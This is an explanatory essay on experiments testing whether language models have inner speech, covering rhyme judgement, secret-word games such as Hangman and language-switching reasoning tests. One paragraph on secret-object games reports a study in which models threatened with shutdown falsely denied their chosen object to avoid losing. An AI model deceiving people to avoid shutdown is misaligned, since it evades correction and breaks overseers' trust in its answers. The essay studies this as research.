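A model sometimes chooses the last word of a line before the rest, which is enough to weaken this test. If it correctly names the rhyme it is about to use, it may have represented only that word. The word would be an intermediate result, perhaps one in words, but it wouldn't show that the model had silently gone through the whole sentence, as the question was meant to reveal. A person could also name a rhyme they had already chosen before composing the rest of the line, so even people don't always need to go through a new line of verse silently to give its last word.

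A word from the middle of the answer would be a better choice, because it usually depends on the words before it and the model is less likely to have chosen it in advance. Binder and colleagues ran a similar test, asking models for the third word of their own answers. Even after training, GPT-4o did no better than always guessing the most common word.

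## Asking whether two words rhyme

Psychologists were asking people to judge rhymes silently long before Mann and Gregory put such questions to a chatbot. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough explain that some consider this a more objective test than asking people to describe their inner speech. A rhyme judgement is either right or wrong, but it tests inner speech only if people must use the sound of their silent words to answer.

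Silent readers of verse seem to hear something like their own voice. People from the north of England say "glass" with a short vowel, while people from the south use a long one. In *Inner Speech during Silent Reading Reflects the Reader's Regional Accent*, Filik and Barber (2011) tracked the eye movements of both groups as they read limericks whose first lines ended in words like "glass" and "class". The last line ended in a word like "mass" or "sparse", which completed the rhyme in one accent but not in the other. A word that didn't rhyme in the reader's own accent disrupted their eye movements. So inner speech often accompanies reading rhymes, but people might be able to recognise a rhyme without it.

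### Judging rhymes while the inner voice is busy

Psychologists test whether people need inner speech for a task by trying to block that speech. In articulatory suppression, people repeat a word or syllable aloud while they do the task, which should make it hard to say other words silently. If they do the task worse as a result, language presumably plays a part in it. The review *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks* describes this reasoning and notes that researchers use many different suppression tasks, so results from different studies may not be comparable.

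People usually judge rhymes better than chance under suppression, which they shouldn't be able to do if the task requires inner speech. Norris, Butterfield and colleagues (2017) report in *Phonological recoding under articulatory suppression* that in earlier studies suppression raised error rates on rhyme judgements by less than 10%, and often not significantly. Two of those studies used invented words, whose sounds nobody could have memorised, and found an effect of only 5%.

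Norris and colleagues found a much larger effect when people also had to remember the words. They showed 36 people short lists, one word every three quarters of a second. Participants pressed a button when a word rhymed with another in the list, and afterwards wrote down the words they remembered. Half of the participants repeated "racket" aloud while the words appeared. Some lists contained rhymes with different spellings, such as "yacht" and "clot", and others contained words that look like rhymes but aren't, such as "give" and "five".

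When the two words were next to each other, people without suppression detected 92% of the differently spelled rhymes, and people with suppression detected 55%. False alarms to the look-alikes rose from 30% to 64% with suppression. People saying "racket" were therefore more likely to respond to pairs like "give" and "five" than to pairs like "yacht" and "clot", which suggests that they relied heavily on spelling.

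Norris and colleagues judge that people under suppression still detected differently spelled rhymes far above chance. They suggest that suppression makes it hard to turn print into sound, so people give up unless the task forces them to do it. The extra memory task probably explains why the drop was so much larger than in earlier studies. It also makes the drop harder to interpret, because people under suppression remembered fewer than two words per list, compared with about three for the others. They may have missed some rhymes because they had forgotten one of the words.

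Norris and colleagues compare these results with those of H.B., a patient whose short-term memory was impaired for things heard but normal for things seen. H.B. recognised 93% of rhymes, whether or not the spellings matched, and rejected 93% of non-rhymes that looked different but only 40% of those that looked alike. H.B. evidently had some access to the words' sounds, since spelling alone would not have revealed the differently spelled rhymes, but couldn't use it reliably to reject non-rhymes with similar spellings.

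Aphasia, an impairment of language that usually follows a stroke or other brain damage, may not offer a cleaner test, because people who have trouble speaking may still have inner speech. Most participants in the pilot study *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia* reported using it frequently. One who reported it less often said he sometimes saw words in his head, as if on a teleprompter, instead of hearing or saying them. He was also unaware of his language deficits, so his description may not be reliable. If it is accurate, he could have words in his head and still fail a rhyme test because they have no sound.

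### People who report little inner speech

In *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) compared 46 adults who reported low levels of inner speech with 47 who reported high levels. In the rhyme task, participants saw two pictures and had to say whether the names of the pictured things rhymed. Using pictures kept the spellings off the screen, though participants could still recall them.

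The group with little inner speech judged rhymes more slowly and less accurately, and did worse on a test of verbal working memory. The groups didn't differ in how well they switched between tasks or in how categories affected their perceptual judgements, so the low group wasn't worse at everything. Nedergaard and Lupyan coined the word "anendophasia" for having no experience of inner speech.

Lind (2025), in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, welcomes the results but objects that they don't show that anyone lacks inner speech completely. People who report little of it may still use it when a task requires it. A reply to both sides, *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example*, argues that anendophasia is a phenomenon of experience, not a theoretical construct. If so, careful descriptions of what people experience would be better evidence for it than rhyme scores.

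Nedergaard and Lupyan also suspect that the differences are often hidden "because people with anendophasia use alternative strategies" (quoted by the British Psychological Society). Someone might mouth the two names or picture how they are spelled. Any such strategy that works is a counterexample to the necessity claim.

The human evidence shows that inner speech helps people judge rhymes, but not that they need it. Their performance drops under suppression but stays above chance. Inner speech could still be necessary if suppression is incomplete and people silently say "clot" between one "racket" and the next. Or people may be able to represent how a word sounds without silently saying it. Baddeley and Lewis, whose work Norris and colleagues discuss, distinguished an "inner voice" that speaks from an "inner ear" that holds sounds. If they are right, a rhyme question tests for the inner ear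 and provides weaker evidence about the inner voice.

### How a text-only model can know about sounds

A language model trained only on text has no recordings of speech to learn from. It may not get a word's letters directly either, because the software may turn "could" into a single token that doesn't show how the word is spelled. But the training text contains a lot of information about sounds, including poems, puns, rhyming dictionaries and pronunciation guides. A model could use these to memorize that "wood" and "could" rhyme, or it could learn how each word sounds and compare the two.

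Suvarna, Khandelwal and Peng (2024), in *PhonologyBench*, asked six models for five rhymes for each of 300 words and checked the answers against an online rhyming dictionary. The best model, GPT-4, was right 69.1% of the time for common words and 46.1% for rare ones. Two people who did the same task dropped even further, from 86.4% to 60.4%, so rare words may just be harder to rhyme. GPT-4's drop therefore may not be a sign of memorisation, even though its training data will have contained more rhymes for common words.

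The way the software splits words into tokens also seems to matter. When Suvarna and colleagues asked for the pronunciation of common words, GPT-4 got 58.0% right if OpenAI's software kept the word whole and 49.2% if it split the word. A model can learn the sound of a whole token directly, but it has to assemble the sound of a split word from pieces that may not match the word's syllables.

Later research looked for these sounds inside a model. McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, studied a small version of Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta. The model starts with a list of numbers for each word's token. They trained a simple classifier to read the word's phonemes, its separate speech sounds, from that list. The classifier identified the correct phonemes for about 96% of words, compared with 42% when they replaced the lists with random numbers.

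A classifier can find information that the model itself never uses, so McLaughlin and colleagues also changed the numbers to see whether the model's rhymes would change. The classifier gave them a direction in the numbers for each vowel. They asked the model for words that rhyme with "leet" and altered its list of numbers, *E*, as follows:

*E*′ = *E* + *c*(*μ* − *ξ*)

Here *ξ* is the direction for the vowel in "leet", *μ* is the direction for another vowel, such as the one in "bed", and *c* is the strength of the change. As *c* increased, the model tended to switch from rhymes with the first vowel to words with the second, so its rhymes depended on its representation of the vowel.

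They also found one component that carries information about a word's sound from the question to the place where the model produces its answer. When they switched off this component and two similar ones, the model could no longer produce a rhyme as a single token. For "plush", it might write "l" and then "ush", and such answers only sometimes rhymed. The model may have relied on spelling instead.

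This is strong evidence that a model can represent the sound of a word as an intermediate result when it produces a rhyme, but much weaker evidence of inner speech. The numbers that the software looks up for a token already encode its phonemes before the network computes anything, and they are the same whenever the token appears. That is more like having a pronouncing dictionary than saying a word to oneself. The experiment also covered only single-token words, and it asked the model to produce rhymes rather than judge whether two words rhyme.

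Liao and Shi (2026), in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, gave models 200 pairs of words that rhyme but differ in their last three letters, and 200 pairs that don't rhyme. They then trained classifiers on the models' activations to tell the two kinds apart. With Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier was right 79.8% of the time at the best of the layers tested, compared with about 50% for a classifier given random numbers. When Liao and Shi put slashes between the letters, so that the model received each letter separately, the classifier's best accuracy rose to 85.1%.

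But the slashes didn't reliably improve models' answers to direct questions about rhyme. Information about rhyme was also generally clearest in the middle layers and weaker by the last one. A model may therefore represent the relevant sounds and still answer wrongly, so a wrong answer is poor evidence that it doesn't represent them.

### How well recent models recognise rhymes

Models that write fluent verse can be bad at finding rhymes. Plecháč, Šeļa and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme Recognition*, asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 to list the rhyming words in 100 poems in each of seven languages. They scored the lists from 0 to 1, penalising both missed rhymes and false ones. The models scored between 0.57 and 0.67 against human annotators on the English poems, while two annotators scored 0.88 against each other.

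The errors suggest that the models relied on spelling. They missed "praise" and "days", whose rhyming sounds are spelled differently, and grouped "she", "blue", "glide" and "alone", which share only a final "e". In one ballad, where only alternate lines rhymed, a model paired neighbouring lines instead, apparently because couplets are common. Plecháč and colleagues attribute the errors to the lack of any phonetic representation, but this explanation is hard to reconcile with what McLaughlin and colleagues found inside Llama. The models more likely had some information about sounds but failed to use it while sorting through a whole poem.

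Plecháč and colleagues also tested RhymeTagger, a fairly simple program that learns which combinations of sounds tend to rhyme from pairs of words that recur at the ends of lines. It scored 0.86 on the English poems, almost as high as the human annotators. Nobody would suppose that RhymeTagger has inner speech, so the necessity claim is false if it applies to anything that can recognise rhymes.

Chinese characters reveal much less about sound than alphabetic spelling does, so tests in Chinese give models less help from spelling. *Phun-Bench* (Yue, Shen and Lu, 2026) replaced characters in familiar four-character idioms with others that sound the same, which turned each idiom into nonsense on the page. Models had to recover the original. Human participants were nearly always right, while GPT-4o scored 61.8%.

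GPT-4o did much better when Yue and colleagues split the task in two. It wrote down the pronunciation of the nonsense correctly 99.6% of the time, and given the pronunciation it found the idiom 94.6% of the time. Someone who took both steps would succeed in about

0.996 × 0.946 ≈ 94%

of cases. If GPT-4o had silently sounded out the characters when asked for the idiom directly, we would expect a score close to 94%, not 62%. This is some of the best evidence that a model can know how words sound without sounding them out before it answers.

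Written reasoning made an even bigger difference in a rhyming task. Yue and colleagues asked models to write a sentence whose last two syllables rhymed with those of another sentence. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded 8.3% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1, which writes a reasoning trace first, succeeded 84.8% of the time. In *LLMs Got Rhythm?* (2026), a study of Greek verse, Claude 4.5's accuracy at identifying rhymes ranged from 26.9% without written reasoning to 53.8% with both written reasoning and reference material that the software looked up for the model. The reasoning therefore doesn't account for the whole difference.

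Models do, however, use many different rhymes when they write. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) counted rhymes at most two lines apart in poems by recent open models. Each model used at least 3,794 different rhyming words, and one produced more than 20,000 different pairs. This variety makes it less likely that a model has memorised every pair separately, though a large model could have memorised a great many. The studies of rhyme recognition had all appeared by June 2026, so they don't cover the strongest models released since then.

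### A test that sets spelling against sound

Text-davinci-003 correctly said that "dog" rhymes with "log" and "wood" with "could". To tell whether such answers come from sound or spelling, a test needs some pairs that don't rhyme and some whose spelling suggests the wrong answer. A study of reading, *Weighing the Cost and Benefit of Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation*, gave people such a test, with 12 pairs of each of four kinds, including look-alikes that don't rhyme, such as "pint" and "mint", and differently spelled rhymes, such as "grade" and "paid".

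The table shows how three simple strategies would score on a test of the same size. The spelling strategy is to answer "yes" whenever the two words' endings are spelled alike.

| Kind of pair | Example | Spelling only | Always "yes" | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look alike, rhyme | dog/log | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Look different, rhyme | wood/could | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Look alike, don't rhyme | cough/though | 0 | 0 | 12 |
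| Look different, don't rhyme | dog/sun | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Total out of 48 | | 24 (50%) | 24 (50%) | 48 (100%) |

Judging rhymes by spelling alone gives a score equal to the share of pairs in which spelling and sound agree, which is half of the pairs in this test. An unbalanced test can make this method look like skill at rhyming. If 40 of the 48 pairs were like "dog" and "log", which look alike and rhyme, or "dog" and "sun", which do neither, spelling alone would score 83%.

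Even on a balanced test, the total score can be misleading. Suppose a model judges a proportion *s* of the pairs by sound and the rest by spelling. It gets every pair right where sound and spelling agree, and a proportion *s* right where they conflict, so its total score is (1 + *s*)/2. A total of 75% would mean that it used sound only half the time. The score on the 24 conflicting pairs is more informative. A model guessing at random would get 18 or more of those right only about 1% of the time.

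The two kinds of conflicting pair also need separate scores, because an average would hide a bias towards "yes". A model with that bias will do well on "wood" and "could" and badly on "cough" and "though". In the experiment by Norris and colleagues, people under suppression did badly on both kinds. They missed many differently spelled rhymes and accepted most of the adjacent look-alikes. A model with the same pattern would be relying on spelling, but it might still have some access to sound, as those people did.

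Some pairs make poor questions because the right answer depends on the speaker's accent. "Glass" and "mass" rhyme in northern England but not in the south. "Drawn" and "on" also rhyme only in some accents, though Plecháč and colleagues count them as a rhyme that models missed. "Cough" and "though" is a poor pair because words ending in "-ough" are a standard example of irregular English spelling, so a model has probably read that these two don't rhyme. A tester should use less famous pairs, ask about each in a new conversation, and not let the model write out any working.

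A model that passes such a test isn't relying on spelling alone, but it could be recalling the pairs from rhyming dictionaries. A test that uses real words can't fully rule that out.

### Invented words

No rhyming dictionary lists "lorten", so a model that correctly answers that it rhymes with "shorten" can't have looked up the pair. It has to work out the rhyme from something more general, such as how English spelling usually corresponds to sound.

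An invented word has no pronunciation except the one its spelling suggests, so it is easy to write pairs that look alike and rhyme, such as "lorten" and "shorten". A chatbot can get those right by comparing spellings. A pair like "fraip" and "drape" is better, because the endings look different but most readers would pronounce them alike. For a pair that looks alike but doesn't rhyme, the tester can match an invented word with a real word that has an irregular pronunciation, such as "zint" with "pint". Most readers would probably rhyme "zint" with "mint", but some might copy the vowel of "pint" because they see the two words together. The tester should therefore ask a few dozen people first and keep only the pairs on which nearly all of them agree.

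Success on pairs like these would be good evidence that the model works out sounds, but failure is much harder to interpret. The software will probably split an invented word into several tokens, and an awkward split may cause the model to get the sound wrong before it compares the two words. The model may also tend to say "no" to any word it doesn't recognise, as text-davinci-003 may have done. And a model that can't work out how "fraip" sounds may still represent the sounds of familiar words correctly, just as a person may know how to say "yacht" without being able to guess the pronunciation of an unfamiliar Dutch word.

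When a model misjudges whether two invented words rhyme, a tester can look for the cause by asking it, in separate conversations, to write out how each word is pronounced. If it gets the pronunciations wrong, its failure on the rhyme is weak evidence about inner speech. If it writes them correctly but can't judge the rhyme without writing, it can work out the sounds but apparently doesn't do so, or can't use the result, when it has to answer immediately.

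## Asking the system to keep a secret

Someone who thinks of a word for others to guess seems to need to keep it in mind until the game ends, perhaps by repeating it silently before each answer. Asking a chatbot to play therefore looks like another test for inner speech. Unlike a request for a rhyme or a last word, the game runs over many replies, so the system has to keep the word between replies as well as think of it.

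### Asking for the secret twice

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) discusses a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot is asked to think of an object and the user tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Suppose the user gives up, and the chatbot names an object that fits all its earlier answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits. This shouldn't happen if the chatbot had settled on an object at the start. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that it makes up each answer on the spot and keeps it consistent with the earlier ones.

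*Demystifying the oracle* (Tufino, 2026) presents a version of the game built for physics classes, in which students can rewind the conversation and ask a question again. In one game, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash said its object was man-made. When asked 16 times from that point whether the object was relatively small, it answered "yes" 14 times and "no" twice. The game ended with a lamp after one "yes" and a car after one "no". But "relatively small" is vague, so a player with a fixed object might also have given different answers.

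*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) reports a cleaner experiment. Shkolnikov showed two open models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, and therefore the same activations, so the models could not have chosen option 3 in one run and option 8 in another. Yet when he asked for the choice, the answers were spread over the ten options. The models could reliably report a secret choice that was given in the text. When the text said the choice was option 8, they gave that option about 99.9% of the probability.

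Because the activations are the same in every run, the model's choice cannot have varied between runs. The model could still have settled on the same option every time, but its answers varied, which is evidence against that.

### A theorem about agents without private memory

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, claim to prove that a chatbot without private memory cannot play such games properly. They define a public-only chat agent as one whose replies depend only on the visible conversation:

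*y*ₜ ~ π(· | *H*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

Here *x*ₜ is the user's latest message, *H*ₜ₋₁ is the conversation before it, and π gives the probability of each possible reply *y*ₜ. The reply can be random, but its probabilities can't depend on anything hidden. An ordinary chatbot fits this definition if the software discards any reasoning trace after each reply.

In a private-state task, the agent first picks a secret from at least two options. It must then answer every message by a fixed rule that depends on the secret and the conversation so far. In Hangman, the secret is a word, and the agent answers each guess by saying where the letter occurs in it.

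Baldelli and colleagues set two requirements for playing such a game. The first, hidden-state consistency, is that the agent's replies must all be correct for some fixed secret. The second, public underdetermination, is that at least one other secret must also fit the conversation until the rules of the game settle what the secret is. This second requirement stops the agent from announcing the word. They prove that no public-only agent can guarantee both.

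To illustrate the proof, suppose the board shows "_ _ a _ _ t", which fits both "planet" and "peanut", and the player guesses "e". If the secret is "planet", the agent must put the "e" in fifth place, and if it is "peanut", in second place. The visible conversation is the same in both cases, so the agent gives each possible reply the same probability in both. It therefore can't be certain to give the correct reply in both cases, and even if it chooses at random, it risks a mistake with at least one of the two secrets.

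But a simple program could work out its secret again before every reply by counting the letters in the player's opening message and taking the word at that position in a fixed list. It stores nothing between turns, so it is a public-only agent. If the word is "planet", the program arrives at it every time, so all its replies are correct for one fixed secret. A player who sees "_ _ a _ _ t" still can't rule out "peanut". The program therefore meets both requirements, which should be impossible under the theorem.

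Under the definition of consistency, the replies need only fit some fixed secret, but the proof requires the agent to be right whichever of the remaining words is the secret. The proof must therefore also assume that the same visible conversation can go with different secrets. This assumption holds if the agent picks its word at random, because it then has to store the result somewhere, but not if the opening message determines the word.

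Baldelli and colleagues could reply that the program's secret isn't really open, since anyone who knew how the program worked could find it. But their definition depends on which secrets are compatible with the conversation, and their proof uses only the rules of the game to decide this. If knowledge of the program counted too, the theorem would show little more than that an agent can't keep a secret that depends on something it has no access to.

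A language model could in principle work like this program. The activations for the opening message are the same every time the network processes it, so if they represented "planet" at the first turn, they would do so at every later turn. Baldelli and colleagues note that a model which always wrote the most probable token would arrive at the same secret whenever it received the same prompt. So the theorem doesn't settle whether a plain chatbot can keep a secret, and we need experiments to find out.

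### Splitting one conversation into branches

In their main experiment, Baldelli and colleagues had a model host a game of Hangman while a simple program guessed letters. After four turns, they copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch, they told the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular word and allowed only "yes" or "no". The five candidates were the revealed word and four others that also fitted the conversation. A model passed if it said "yes" to the revealed word and "no" to the rest. In a second game, the model played a patient with a hidden illness, and the program asked about symptoms.

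The researchers ran each combination of model, game and type of memory 50 times. In some runs, the model saw only the visible conversation. In others, it also saw all its earlier reasoning traces. In a third set, it had a private notepad, which a separate step updated after every reply and which the model could read before the next one. The table gives the percentage of runs that each model passed. The notepad rows are for the version in which the separate step rewrote the whole notepad each time.

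| Game and memory | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, conversation only | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Hangman, reasoning kept | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Hangman, notepad | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |
| Illness, conversation only | 2 | 26 | 12 | 14 |
| Illness, reasoning kept | 66 | 54 | 16 | 82 |
| Illness, notepad | 70 | 96 | 18 | 56 |

A model that guessed could also pass occasionally. If it said "yes" to each candidate with probability *q*, independently of the others, it would pass with probability *q*(1 − *q*)⁴, which is highest at about 8%, when *q* is one in five. The conversation-only scores in Hangman, between 2% and 12%, are about what guessing could produce, so they are not evidence that the models worked out the same word in every branch.

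The results of the illness game are less clear. GPT-OSS 120B passed 26% of the time from the conversation alone, well above 8%. Baldelli and colleagues also tested four existing memory systems, which save and retrieve parts of the conversation but aren't designed to keep a model's private choices. In Hangman, these systems did no better than the plain models. But with one of them, Mem0, GPT-OSS 120B passed the illness game 50% of the time, close to the 54% it reached when all its reasoning was kept. The model often named sarcoidosis when told to reveal the illness. It may sometimes have reached the same diagnosis in every branch, much as the program reaches "planet", though the experiment didn't test this.

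Private memory does not guarantee success either. Qwen3 32B passed the illness game less than a fifth of the time even with a notepad. Small differences between conditions also mean little, because each condition had only 50 runs. With its reasoning kept, GPT-OSS 120B passed the Hangman test 82% of the time in the main experiment, but at least 94% of the time when Baldelli and colleagues repeated the test with the split after two, four, six or eight turns. It still passed only 8% to 18% of the time without private memory, so the large gap remained.

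### Four ways to fail

Baldelli and colleagues sort the failures into four types:

- In leakage, the model gives the secret away in the visible conversation before anyone asks it to.
- In over-confirmation, it says "yes" to the revealed word but also to at least one other candidate.
- In state substitution, it denies the revealed word and says "yes" to a different one.
- In all denial, it says "no" to every candidate.

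The most common failure depended on the model and the game. Without private memory, GPT-OSS 120B often confirmed several words in Hangman but usually denied every illness in the medical game. Qwen3 32B often leaked the illness. Leaking the illness breaks the rules, but it doesn't show that the model had no secret. Confirming several words is better evidence that no single word was guiding the answers, because a player who had "planet" in mind would have no reason to accept "peanut" too.

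The results are harder to interpret when a model denies every candidate word. If it never chose a secret word, each "no" is correct, and only its claim to have chosen one is false. Yet Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) treat this pattern as deception in *Lying to Win*. They had models secretly select one of three to five objects, then split the conversation into branches and asked about a different object in each. With no threat in the instructions, none of the three models denied every object. When the instructions said that the model would be shut down if it lost, Qwen3 235B denied every object in 42% of games and Gemini 2.5 Flash in about 27%, while GPT-4o never did.

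Marioriyad and colleagues also required the model to write its selected object in every reply, and they copied the full conversation into each branch. The model could therefore read its earlier choice, so their test measures whether it admits a choice more than whether it can remember one. Their measure counts only the "yes" and "no" answers, so it can't distinguish a model that denied the object it had written down from one that switched to a new object in each branch to avoid losing.

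### Guessing numbers and looking for contradictions

A secret number allows a test based on probability. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked in separate conversations whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, 200 times for each number. If a model really has a number and answers honestly, the probability of a "yes" to 7 is the probability that it chose 7. The ten probabilities of "yes" must then add up to 1:

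P("yes" to 1) + P("yes" to 2) + … + P("yes" to 10) = 1

For most of the models, the sum was close to 0 because they almost always said "no". Huang and colleagues suggest that the models' answers reflected how likely each guess was to be right, which is only one in ten, so a system answering this way will deny every number.

Although a sum far from 1 is evidence against a stored number, a sum near 1 doesn't show that the model has one. A system that said "yes" at random a tenth of the time would also get a sum of 1 across ten numbers. One version of GPT-4o scored 1.085 for the numbers 1 to 10, but its sum was 2.18 for 1 to 3 and 0.08 for 1 to 20, so its good score for 1 to 10 looks like a coincidence.

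Other studies look for contradictions between answers. In a second game by Huang and colleagues, the model was asked to think of an object and then answer up to 250 questions about how it compared with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o answered every question without contradicting itself in 13.5% of 200 games. When the researchers told it the object at every step, it still succeeded in only 21% of games, and in 27.5% when they also supplied the correct rankings. Most of the contradictions would therefore probably have occurred even if the model had remembered its object, although Huang and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the lack of a stored object.

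A model can also avoid contradictions without having a secret. Tufino mentions a "surprise" version of twenty questions, described by the physicist John Archibald Wheeler, in which nobody chooses an object beforehand and one emerges from the questions and answers. A player can stay consistent by checking each answer against the earlier ones. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025) includes a game in which the model picks a secret word from a list and loses if it contradicts itself. A model can do just as well at this game by improvising carefully as by remembering a word.

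Standard tests of working memory have a simpler problem: the model can reread what it should be remembering. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025), models had to repeat lists of up to 50 digits, forwards or backwards, with the digits still in their prompt. People typically manage about seven digits forwards and five backwards, but they have to answer without seeing the list. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) acknowledges that a model given the history of a spatial memory test no longer has to maintain information, only work with it.

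Huang and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with a mind-reading trick. They asked models to think of four numbers without revealing them, then to duplicate, move and remove numbers over several turns. The model set one number aside along the way, and the last number left would match it if the model had followed the steps correctly. Most models that answered without written reasoning rarely got a match, and the best got one 26% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which writes a reasoning trace, got a match every time.

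DeepSeek-R1 could have done this without remembering anything from the first turn. The trick works with any four numbers, and Huang and colleagues waited until the final message to ask for both the last number and the one set aside. A model could make up four numbers at that point and carry out all the steps in a single trace, or recognise the trick and give the same number twice. So a match is no evidence that the model chose its numbers at the start.

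### Losing a word and never having one

On 25 November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues played Hangman with GPT-5.1 in ChatGPT. It claimed to be thinking of a five-letter word and said the word contained no "A". They then asked it to be completely honest about whether the word was written anywhere in the conversation. If it couldn't see the word there, they asked it to admit that it didn't "have" one. GPT-5.1 replied that it had no hidden place to store a word and that its earlier claim was "role-play".

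This is probably true, but the wording of the question almost guaranteed the answer, and chatbots' descriptions of themselves are unreliable. Baldelli and colleagues could have checked the denial by splitting the conversation into branches, but they used that method only on the open models.

Their game with Gemini 3 is more informative, because the website displayed a summary of the model's reasoning. At the first turn, the summary gave "GALAXY" as the secret word, and Gemini drew six blanks. When the researchers asked whether there was an "A", the new summary gave the word as "JUNGLE", and Gemini answered no. Gemini had apparently chosen a word in its reasoning trace, which some would count as a kind of inner speech, but the word was gone by the next turn.

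The secret-word game therefore tests whether a system retains something between turns, not whether it thinks silently while composing a reply. A person who forgot everything after each answer and had only a transcript to go by would lose at Hangman, however much they talked to themselves while answering. A program that saved "planet" in a file would win without any inner speech. So neither passing nor failing the test shows whether a system has inner speech.

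*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) studies when a model settles on an answer within a single reply. It compares the scores the model gives, as it writes, to continuations that mean "yes" and "no". The model counts as committed once the eventual answer takes a clear lead and never loses it, provided this happens before the answer can be read from the text. A model could commit early in this sense in every reply and still carry no secret over to the next turn.

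If a system passes the secret-word test, a tester can find out how by pasting the visible conversation into a new session and asking for the word there. A system that kept the word in a notepad will no longer have access to it, while one that works the word out from the conversation should give the same answer. The tester should repeat this with several games, because models give some words more often than others. GPT-OSS 120B revealed "planet" most often, so it might give that word again even without its notes. A word from a notepad is only text that the model has read back. But if a model without notes kept giving the same unusual word, it would be worth looking for that word in its activations.

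## Answering a problem through the choice of language

When a tester asks a language model to solve a problem without showing any working, the model may reply with a solution it has memorised. In *Beyond Chains of Thought*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2025) gave models a problem together with an unrelated task, and the solution to the problem determined which language the model should use for the task. A model could therefore show that it had solved the problem without writing down the solution or any of the steps.

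### How the test works

One item begins "If 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5, respond immediately in", followed by the name of a language, such as German. If 2 + 5 is greater, the model must respond in English. The item then gives a task, such as saying what colour the sky is. Since 11 is greater than 7, the model should answer "Der Himmel ist blau" rather than "The sky is blue". Neither reply mentions the sums, so the model has to compare them before it starts to write.

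Hagendorff and Fabi wanted to measure how much reasoning a model can do in its activations, and weren't looking for inner speech in particular. The test prevents a model from writing out its working, but the model could still choose the right language by comparing 11 and 7 as quantities, without silently using words.

The test is based on the Stroop test from psychology, in which people see a word such as "red" printed in green ink and have to name the colour of the ink. People make more mistakes when the word and the ink disagree, because they read the word automatically. Language models similarly tend to reply in the language of the prompt. All the prompts were in English and the right reply was always in another language, so the models had to overcome this tendency as well as solve the problem.

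The problems covered eight kinds of reasoning: arithmetic, causal, logical, moral, social, spatial, temporal and linguistic. One asked whether sound travels faster in solids or in gases, and another whether a class that starts at 10:55 and lasts an hour and three quarters ends at 12:40 or 12:50. There were 250 problems of each kind, and each appeared twice, once for each order of its clauses, for a total of 4,000. The researchers wrote three templates for each kind and had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 write variations, some of which became templates for further variations.

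They tested 18 models at a temperature of 0, cut each reply off after ten tokens, and used software to identify its language. They left out reasoning models because some could use a hidden reasoning trace to work out which language to answer in, and others tend to reason in English whatever language the prompt asks for.

### What the models scored in early 2025

GPT-4.5 did best, with about 75% correct. Grok-2 scored 67.2%, Llama 3.1 405B 65.6% and Llama 4 Scout only 11.5%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini also scored below 40%. A model that chose between the two languages at random would have scored 50%, so poor reasoning can't fully explain such low scores. These models must also have tended to stay in English.

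GPT-4.5 had its largest lead in social reasoning, where it scored 94.6% and the next best model 65.2%. Hagendorff and Fabi suggest that it may be unusually good at reasoning about what people believe. But GPT-4.5 wrote most of the items, and a model may do better on items in its own phrasing.

Newer models sometimes did worse than older ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 54.2%, compared with 61.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 58%, compared with 65.4% for Llama 3.1 70B. The newer models may have been worse at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, or less likely to switch from the user's language.

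Apparently no one has published results on this test for models released since. In the closest later studies, models give their answers in the ordinary way. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that on fairly easy mathematics problems in 11 languages, models often had the answer before writing any reasoning, but there was little sign of this on competition problems.

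### Always English and always switching

The right reply was never in English, so a model that ignored the problem and always switched languages would have scored 100%. Hagendorff and Fabi therefore ran a smaller test of 800 items where English was the right choice. The models averaged 86.5% on this reversed version, and the researchers concluded that shortcuts were unlikely to be a major factor in the original test.

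The average shows that models generally weren't switching languages whenever a question mentioned another language. But a model that always replied in English, which is what models do by default, would score 100% on the reversed test, so a high reversed score means little without the main score. The table shows what some simple strategies would score if both tests used each clause order equally often.

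| How the model chooses its language | Main test | Reversed test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always English | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Always switches | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Obeys whichever clause comes first | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Switches at random three times in four | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| Obeys the true clause | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Every strategy that ignores the problem averages 50%. To see what a higher average means, suppose a model works out which clause is true on a proportion *k* of the items and obeys it. On the rest, it guesses, and switches with probability *g*. Its scores will be

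main = *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*

reversed = *k* + (1 − *k*)(1 − *g*)

When we add these, *g* drops out:

*k* = main + reversed − 1

A model that scored 75% on the main test and 86.5% on the reversed one would therefore have worked out the right clause on about 61% of items. If it had scored only 25% on the reversed test, it would not have worked out the right clause on any of them.

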